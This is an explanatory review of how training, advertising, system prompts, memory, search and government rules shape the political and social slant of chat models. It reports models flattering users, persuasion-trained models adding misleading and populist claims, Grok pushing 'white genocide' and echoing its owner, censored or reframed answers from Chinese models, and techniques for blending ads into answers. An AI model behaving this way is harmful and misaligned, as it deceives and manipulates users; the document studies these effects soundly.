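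*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. It also reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

Because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, this is good causal evidence that endorsement raises approval. But the study measured intentions right after a conversation, and people may later change their minds. A company that looks only at thumbs ratings and A/B tests has the same limitation, since it would see higher ratings and more willingness to return but not that a user never apologized to a friend.

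### Training models to win an audience

Companies can also train a model to win customers, voters or followers for whoever uses it. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different invented biographies, read both and chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each simulated person had thought. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

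After training with text feedback, the models usually beat their earlier selves by a few points. Llama won 55.9 percent of the sales contests and 54.9 percent of the elections, where 50 percent would be a tie. Qwen won 57.5 percent of the social media contests but only 50.5 percent in sales. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new texts of each kind for problems:

| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
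|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| False campaign claims | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behavior | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| False claims in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The populist rhetoric is the clearest case of a changed framing. Before training, one candidate's statement called him a defender of the Constitution without saying who was attacking it. After training, the statement took the same side in the election but blamed the "radical progressive left" for an assault on the Constitution.

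The paper's headline percentages make the effects look larger than they are. The 40 percent rise in Qwen's misleading sales claims amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, but the paper's tables show the vote gain for Llama and the disinformation increase for Qwen.

The results also don't show a simple trade of honesty for success. Qwen's sales pitches won barely more contests after training, yet more of them were misleading. Llama's social media posts won more often and contained fewer false claims. Competition seems to push a model toward whatever the audience likes, which is only sometimes dishonest.

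El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims rose again for both models and both training methods. On average, false campaign claims did not increase, and posts that encouraged unsafe behavior became slightly rarer. The finding on populism is therefore among the more reliable ones, though each increase is modest.

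The simulated audience is the biggest limitation. GPT-4o mini may favor slogans that real voters would find tiresome, and it could not look up whether a claim was true. In the only test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), very close to the simulated result. No real voters read the campaign statements, and no real users saw the posts. People who know the candidate or have read the article might react badly to a made-up claim that the simulated audience favored.

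### Advertising in assistants

Advertising adds a third party with an interest in the answer. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. It promised to label the ads and place them below the answer, and said they would not influence what ChatGPT writes or appear near sensitive topics such as politics and health. The following month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads.

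Those rules resemble the design in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The model writes its answer without advertising, and a separate system then places finished ads between paragraphs without changing or reordering the model's sentences. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, and the system multiplies each bid by an estimate of how well the category fits the surrounding text. If a hotel chain bids $2, that bid might be worth $1.60 after a paragraph on where to stay, with a fit of 0.8, but only $0.20 after a paragraph on flights, with a fit of 0.1.

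This separation keeps sponsors out of the text, but it doesn't remove every incentive. An answer about poor sleep offers a more valuable ad slot if it discusses mattresses than if it discusses night shifts. If a company used advertising income as a reward signal, or to choose between versions in an A/B test, its model would gradually shift toward the mattress answer without any advertiser asking for it. This research found no evidence that a company does so.

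Other researchers want to put the sponsor inside the answer. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdSteer*, raise the probability of sponsored words while the model writes. At each step where the system intervenes, the new probability of a token *v* is

*P*′(*v*) ∝ *P*(*v*) · exp(*b*) if *v* continues a sponsored name, and *P*′(*v*) ∝ *P*(*v*) otherwise

Here *b* is the strength of the push. The formula has the same form as the one for preference training, with a commercial bonus in place of the reward. If the model has begun to write a brand name and would finish it with a probability of 20 percent, a *b* of 2 raises that to 65 percent. The system acts only after the model has started a sponsored name without the push, so it mostly turns possible mentions into actual ones. The model needs no retraining, and the sponsor can change from one day to the next.

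Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PILA*, use a second model to rewrite a finished answer so that it includes an advertisement. The operator can adjust how prominent the ad is with a setting called ρ:

log π_ρ = log π_ad + ρ · log(π_ad / π_ref)

π_ad is the rewriting model, and π_ref is the same model before it learned to insert ads. Suppose the rewriting model chooses a prominent wording 40 percent of the time and the original would have done so 20 percent of the time. At ρ = 1, the share rises to 64 percent. The rewriting model marks the sponsored passage with tags, which would let a company label it for the reader.

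An AI judge scored these rewritten answers on relevance, coherence and the effectiveness of the ad. None of these scores measures whether the advice is still impartial, so a smooth recommendation of an overpriced hotel could do well on all three. To test how a model handles a conflict between the user's interests and the sponsor's, researchers would have to include a better option that the sponsor doesn't sell and count how often the model still recommends that option.

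Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Zelch and others that ads can be hard to recognize when a model blends them subtly into its answer. Under US Federal Trade Commission policy, an ad is deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent. In a small survey of 48 people in April 2025, 65 percent called ads in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4 percent called them acceptable. The most common worry was hidden influence.

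Nearly all of this evidence concerns products, and it doesn't show that advertising has changed how any assistant describes a social group or a political question. But the techniques don't depend on the subject. "Advocacy" is one of the six largest ad categories in the dataset behind *PILA*, alongside cars, food and travel. A system that can insert a shampoo brand into an answer could also insert a campaign group's preferred term for a tax or a border policy. OpenAI's rule against ads near political topics would exclude the most obvious cases as long as its software correctly identifies those topics, but the software could easily classify a question about rising rents as personal finance.

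### Do business customers want inoffensive text?

Developers also earn money from companies that build chatbots into their own products, and a bank or an airline presumably doesn't want its assistant to offend anyone. If developers train their models to suit such customers, the models will probably hedge, avoid assigning blame and use framings that few people object to. This hypothesis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin and mostly indirect.

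In *ELEPHANT*, models avoided giving clear guidance four times as often as people did, which fits the hypothesis. The hypothesis also fits El and Zou's experience with OpenAI, which rejected their attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o mini through its developer service because the job involved election content. El and Zou found no comparable limits on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media. But a company may avoid election content because of legal risk or public criticism, regardless of what its business customers think.

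Olmo 3, an open model, gives some reason to doubt that cautious customers explain cautious models. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, doesn't depend on banks and airlines for its income. Yet among the coherent replies that Yang and colleagues scored, the share that avoided direct guidance rose from 59 percent in the base model to 89 percent after supervised fine-tuning. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the avoidance could have come from the commercial models used to generate many of Olmo's training examples, but it shows that a developer without cautious customers can still end up with a cautious model.

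Business customers also want different things. A bank may prefer bland text, but political campaigns seeking votes did better with sharper rhetoric in El and Zou's simulation. A useful test would put the same social questions to the business and consumer versions of one model. Even then, a difference could come from the instructions the company adds to its consumer app rather than from what customers asked for.

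## Instructions, memory and search added in the product

People usually use a chat model through an app, and the company behind the app adds text to the conversation before the model answers. The company can shift a framing for all its users within minutes by changing that text, and can reverse the shift just as fast.

### What the model reads before the question

The probability of an answer *y* depends on all the text that the model receives:

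*p*(*y* | *s*, *m*, *d*, *x*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *m* the notes from memory, *d* the retrieved documents and *x* the user's question. Training changes *p* itself. A product team leaves *p* alone and changes *s*, *m* or *d*.

An instruction can name a perspective to include or a kind of source to distrust. Memory brings in what the user wrote before, so a tenant who once complained about a landlord may get an answer about homelessness that starts with rents. When the model summarizes facts and phrases from search results, its answer will probably omit whatever they leave out.

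Several companies may write parts of one system prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes the first instructions and a firm that builds an app on the model then adds its own. Models prioritize these instructions over the user's message.

The same study tested whether the placement of information affects a model's output. The researchers told six commercial models which of 50 groups their audience belonged to, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six described demographic groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was larger in larger models. Rankings of who should receive a resource could also move further from the baseline. The study measured bias in the descriptions by sentiment, which captures tone better than framing. The result still matters for memory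 features, because the company decides where in the hidden text to put its notes on the user.

Even a careful instruction can influence a framing. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage on export controls from the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The passage instructs Claude to confirm that a suspension happened, give a fair account without opinions of its own, and point to a linked statement for anything further. Users who want to know more are therefore directed to the framing chosen by whoever wrote that statement.

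### Grok's instructions in 2025

There is an unusually full public record of such changes to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. In February 2025, users found the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in its system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI cofounder said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. The company removed it. The line told Grok to disregard search results that said either man spread misinformation, so that its answers about who spreads misinformation would omit them both.

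On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a false claim about white people in South Africa, in replies to people who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one of them, who ran a baseball podcast's account, had asked for a player's statistics. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised more checks and posted Grok's prompts online.

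A model receives its system prompt with every question, even when the instructions are irrelevant. This is probably why an instruction about South Africa affected Grok's answer to a question about baseball. After the change, Grok's answers brought up South Africa to users who had shown no interest in it. A test of Grok's stance on South Africa would have missed this effect.

xAI gave Grok broader instructions over the July 4 weekend, after Musk complained that it was "parroting legacy media". xAI told it to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims as long as it could substantiate them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes a reply from those days in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Grok then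 praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI withdrew the directive on July 8, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

It is hard to tell how much the "politically incorrect" line contributed. xAI's account of the episode quoted another instruction, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noticed that this text doesn't appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. An outsider who studied those prompts to explain the posts would have lacked part of the evidence.

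Grok 4, which xAI introduced the same month, showed a slant that no known instruction called for. When users asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, even though its system prompt instructed it to seek sources representing all parties. xAI explained that when someone asks the model what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinion but that xAI made it, so it looks up what the company or Musk has said.

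Whether Grok searched for Musk's views depended on the question. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that asking "Who should one" instead of "Who do you" led to a longer answer with a range of sources. AFP found that Grok consulted Musk's posts only for certain questions. When asked about the New York mayoral election, Grok found no post by Musk on the race, but its answer still included the objection that a candidate's minimum wage proposal could conflict with "Elon's vision".

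xAI dealt with this by adding an instruction, "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and said it was also working on a fix to the model. A prompt is a quick remedy for a habit that training has produced. OpenAI used one in the same way when it first tried to restrain its flattering GPT-4o update.

### How far a prompt can move a model

The *New York Times* tried to measure the effect of the changes to Grok. Its reporters used the API, the programming interface that lets software query a model directly, to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago. They preceded the questions with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates.

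The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports two answers Grok gave when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. The May 16 version said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. After the July instructions, Grok answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents.

By July 11, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times*, as quoted by FlowingData.

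The number of answers that moved in each direction is not strong evidence by itself. The narrowest split that fits this description is 21 answers moving right and 14 moving left, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The timing is more convincing. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the antisemitic posts shifted the answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this days later. The *Times* also tested "Unprompted Grok", a business version without these instructions, and got much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

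If the reporters used the same underlying model throughout, only the prompts can explain these differences. The test would then be much better evidence of cause than a comparison between two companies' chatbots. But Grok 4 came out in July, so a change of model may explain part of the later shift.

Instructions meant to push Grok to the right moved some answers to the left, possibly because they were general and left the model to interpret them. Grok could make politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but it had to judge what counted as well substantiated from what it learned in training. It may have found plenty of material for the conservative side on taxes and less on discrimination. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word.

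A specific demand can work where a general one fails. Grok had named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and Musk wrote that he would fix this by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). Because the question has no agreed answer, the change was entirely one of framing. Single answers can mislead about the trend, however. On July 8, Grok wrote that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and by July 11 it recognized only two, even though most of the answers that had moved left since May were on social issues.

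Nobody seems to have repeated the 41-question test on Grok in 2026. The Russian news report *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test before the midterm elections in which Grok favored Republicans and GPT favored Democrats. The two disagreed in more than 90 percent of cases. This suggests that Grok still leans right of its rivals, but it doesn't show whether the lean comes from instructions or training.

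The name "Grok" also identifies the model behind an answer less reliably than it used to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* that a product called Grok Bot will use other companies' models. If xAI adds its own instructions to Anthropic's Claude, both companies will shape the slant of the answers.

### What memory adds

A system prompt is usually the same for all users, whereas memory varies by user. ChatGPT condenses earlier conversations into notes and uses the notes in later conversations, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. A user who has often written to ChatGPT as a Democrat and one who has often written as a Republican may therefore get different answers about the same Senate race.

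*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, measured this in the real accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, participants installed a browser extension that used their accounts to ask ChatGPT a set of questions about the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote. Participants had told the researchers about their politics, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

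The extension sent every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repetition matters because ChatGPT seldom gives the same answer twice. With one answer of each kind, the team couldn't have told an effect of memory from ordinary variation. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated all four answers from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side), without knowing which ones had used memory. The memory effect is

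(average gap between an answer with memory and one without) − (average gap between two answers in the same setting)

Suppose the two answers with memory score −1 and −2, and the two answers without memory score 0 and +1. The four pairs across settings differ by 1, 2, 2 and 3 points, an average of 2. The two answers within each setting differ by 1 point, which is ordinary variation. Subtracting it from the average leaves 1 point as the effect of memory.

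In the real data, this effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (*p* < 0.001). The project summarizes it as "more partisan slant", but the measure shows only that memory changes the slant, not that it moves answers further from the middle. In one of the project's own examples, memory moved the answer toward the middle. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

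The second finding is that answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party with memory on (*p* < 0.05). That is about 0.08 points, the same average shift as if one answer in twelve moved by a full point and the rest didn't move. A Democrat and a Republican who asked the same question would get answers about 0.17 points further apart than without memory. Few readers would notice this in a single answer. It could matter more across many millions of users, but the study didn't test whether it changes anyone's opinion or vote.

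Of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, the judges counted only 2 that recommended a candidate outright. Both came with memory on, but both would fall there by chance one time in four. Sources and tone hardly differed between the settings, and the team attributes the shift to what the answers emphasize. If that is right, memory changes framing but not most of the things a simple audit would count.

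Because each participant served as their own comparison, this is good causal evidence that memory changes answers. The evidence for the direction of the change is weaker, and the team calls all its numbers preliminary. If an AI judge has a constant lean, it would cancel out when the same judge rates answers with and without memory. It would be a bigger problem if the judges could recognize personalized answers by their structure, which did differ from that of answers without memory.

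The study may also understate personalization as a whole. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often access a user's full name and approximate location, and both can hint at the user's politics.

### What search brings in

Search can add a partisan framing that no one at the AI company intended. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots use "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites had recently covered. As quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), the chatbots cited at least one such site in 48.2 percent of 168 answers. Only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan.

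The analysts built their questions from the sites' own coverage, so 48.2 percent is not the rate for election questions in general. Each chatbot answered only 24 questions. ChatGPT cited the sites in 17 answers and Grok in 7, a fairly clear difference, but the five products in between are too close to rank. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) points out that NewsGuard has an interest in the result, since it sells reliability labels for news sites.

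Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The analysts think this may have more to do with how often left-leaning sites publish than with any political bias in the chatbots. As with state media in the training text, the side that produces more pages has more chances to be picked up. With search, this can happen within days of publication, without further training.

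NPR's investigation *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) shows how such a source can affect an answer. It describes sites of unknown origin that target important House races. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan". Its source was the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

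That answer could be entirely true. McCann may well have the most detailed plan online, because somebody set up a website to describe it. ChatGPT ranked candidates by the amount of published detail, which gave an advantage to whoever had flooded the search results. NPR found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites, so how a company ranks and filters sources can matter as much as its model.

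Ordinary search engines have similar problems. In a test NPR conducted with NewsGuard, reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. For the most part, chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them. But readers can see several outlets side by side in a list of links, which they can't do when a chatbot merges the sources into one account.

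Omissions are harder to count than citations. According to Fox News, the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, asked three major chatbots for the latest developments about the Democratic candidate Graham Platner and complained that they largely ignored a controversy over old Reddit posts. Gemini mentioned a magazine cover instead. One question about one candidate can't establish a pattern, and the cause of the omission could be the search results, the model's selection from them or an instruction to avoid personal attacks.

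Citation counts also don't measure a site's influence on framing, because a chatbot can cite a partisan site for a date and take its framing from somewhere else. To measure that influence, researchers would have to ask the same question with and without the site in the search results and compare which causes and people the two answers mention, which none of these audits did.

### The app and the programming interface

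Most research on slant uses the API because it is cheap and easy to automate, but the API leaves out much of what a company adds to its app.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared the responses of ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the ChatGPT website with their responses through the API. Another model played a user drifting into conspiracy theories or delusions, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For half of the conversations, research assistants pasted its messages into the website by hand. For the rest, software sent them through the API. OpenAI's documentation describes the API versions as the models used in ChatGPT and as intended for this kind of testing.

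ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, through the API as on the website. It also referred users to outside help a fortieth as often through the API. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was much smaller, and the website did slightly worse. Researchers therefore can't use a fixed adjustment to estimate website behavior from API results. The study is small, and its two human graders agreed only moderately, although the main results held with either grader's ratings.

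The API version of ChatGPT-5 also changed over time under the same model name. In August 2025 it showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior (such as pushing back). By October the ratio had roughly reversed.

A larger comparison covers more products and includes social bias. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes, within seconds of each other. They switched off memory and, where possible, web search. On a test of social stereotypes, the two routes ranked OpenAI's models in opposite orders:

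| Correct answers on the stereotype test | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |

The largest difference was in sycophancy, measured with the paired accounts of quarrels from *ELEPHANT*. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both parties 28.4 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, and a version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19 points more often. API measurements may therefore understate how readily these apps side with the user.

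Hidden system prompts don't seem to explain much of the difference in scores between app and API. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated system prompts for five of the products to the API requests, and the average difference fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and a company may run a somewhat different version of the model in its app. The team could not check either possibility from outside.

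A model may answer a political question through the API but decline to answer it in the app. In the test Antipov describes, the ordinary chatbots declined to give voting advice, and the partisan preferences appeared only when the testers used the API. Those preferences may still affect which facts an app emphasizes when it declines to recommend anyone, but a test that asks models to pick a candidate can't detect that.

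## What governments require of models

Governments can give a company reasons to change its system prompt, which it can do overnight. The United States and China both have rules on how models handle political and social subjects. The US rules apply to models the government buys, so a company that doesn't want the contract can ignore them. China's rules determine which models a company may offer to the public.

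### American purchasing rules

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
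- **Ideological neutrality:** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" matters because much of the slant in language models probably arises unintentionally, from lopsided training text or a slight majority among raters. The order also lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results, so it may tolerate some slant that a vendor admits to. If a vendor breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

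Russell Vought, the White House budget director, set out the details on December 11, 2025, in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data (often called a model card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

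For some uses, such as a public-facing chatbot, an agency may also request system prompts, the types of output that filters block, political bias test results, and details of any training outside the United States. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with other governments' rules. Kraus (2025) notes in *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order* that these governments include US states as well as foreign countries.

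The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems too. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration and models under free open-source licenses, but agencies should still check those models themselves. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise.

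The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued on May 8, 2026, mentions framing explicitly. Unless a user asks for a particular perspective, a model's answers must not "intentionally embed partisan framing in generic informational queries". Contractors must test for bias, correct it at their own expense and check again every year, and the department can withhold payment if they don't. The clause doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department is still working out how to apply the policy to research.

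The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has gone further in its drafts. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the March and June versions. The March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the principles, while the June draft would require them to ensure it. The June draft also lists ways a developer might introduce ideology, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning, search sources and system prompts. It would let the government test models without warning, using benchmarks it need not reveal unless it takes action against the contractor.

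Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of that draft, and the principles were among the disputed points (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then issued a policy for new contracts without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The policy took effect on October 19 with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), so it may differ from the June draft on these points.

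### The case for the rules and against them

The order cites examples of overcorrection. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images, which resembles the Gemini episode of 2024. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. An agency that uses a chatbot to inform citizens has good reason to want accurate, nonpartisan answers, and buyers routinely set conditions on what they buy. The order also acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market.

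Critics mainly object that the order imposes a viewpoint in the name of neutrality. DEI is the only dogma it names, and its description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, which are subjects of research as well as political slogans. Suppose a model explains the high rate of homelessness among Black Americans partly by past discrimination in housing. An official could regard this explanation as historically accurate or as ideological, and a vendor who fears losing a contract might train the model to leave it out. Critics also reject the premise that DEI is a bias. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes the chair of a congressional caucus on DEI, who describes DEI's principles as rooted in the Constitution's unfinished promises.

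The later documents weaken this objection. Vought's memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", and GSA dropped its own reference to DEI in June. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) says the memo reads more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. But the order's wording remains in force, and Axios reports that David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, had described the order as aimed mainly at DEI.

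The two principles can also conflict. For example, an answer that emphasizes rents as a cause of homelessness could be well supported and still look partisan, since Democrats are more likely than Republicans to blame a lack of affordable housing. How an agency would settle this depends on its tests. The memo suggests pairs of prompts on political topics, such as requests to defend and to criticize Housing First. Such a test would catch a model that writes only one of the two essays, but not one that writes both equally well and always attributes homelessness to high rents when someone simply asks why people are homeless.

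No court seems to have ruled on Executive Order 14319. A federal judge in Maryland refused to block a different order, which requires contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities". Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule* reports that the judge found the critics had not shown a likely violation of free speech. That ruling is only a rough guide to the AI order, which raises a somewhat different question because it concerns what a product writes.

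There also seems to be no public evidence that a vendor has changed a model because of the order. Such evidence would be hard to find, because a vendor could adjust only the version it sells to the government, and companies that test their models for political neutrality may have had other reasons to do so. The memo gives agencies access to system prompts and test results but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

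### China's conditions for public services

In the summer of 2023, China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Pan and Xu summarize the main duties in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026). Services must uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of social and national ideals. They must not produce content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Developers must also make sure their training data is lawful, and prevent illegal content by screening answers and retraining their models.

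In China, a service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank.

CEIAS also describes the test required for approval. A provider submits 2,000 questions that cover several kinds of risk, and the model must respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of them, either by refusing or by answering within officially approved limits. It must not refuse more than 5 percent of the harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords.

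The regulator's reports show that enforcement affects how companies train models. Pan and Xu quote its account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which the developer BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic content. The regulator has an interest in reporting success, and its account doesn't measure whether the models' answers changed. The account is still more direct evidence of a government changing how companies build models than anything public about the American order.

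### Refusing, omitting and reframing

A model can satisfy a content rule by refusing to answer, omitting the sensitive part, or reframing the subject. When a model refuses, the user at least knows that something is missing, but an answer that omits the sensitive part may look complete. One Chinese model both omitted and reframed when Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China. It left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet lawfully to create a clean space and protect people's rights.

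Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent, while the American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even excluding refusals.

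The gap in accuracy was less consistent. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were in the same range as the GPT models, at about 8 percent, although BaiChuan's rate may partly reflect how rarely it answered. Some errors were invented, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology.

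These measures probably miss a lot of reframing. Pan and Xu counted a response as completely inaccurate only if it failed to convey the key parts of the correct answer. A response that called a journalist's arrest a lawful measure against a threat to the state would pass if it identified the journalist and mentioned the arrest.

The CEIAS test, from April 2026, measured reframing directly. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and, separately, Taiwan. The topics ranged from food to human rights. Claude scored how far content about China had replaced content about the country in question. When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then turned to the Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peace.

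On the ten topics with the most replacement, the share of answers in which China substantially displaced the other country was:

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Questions about food, geography and most economic topics caused no such problem unless they were about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first wrote that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

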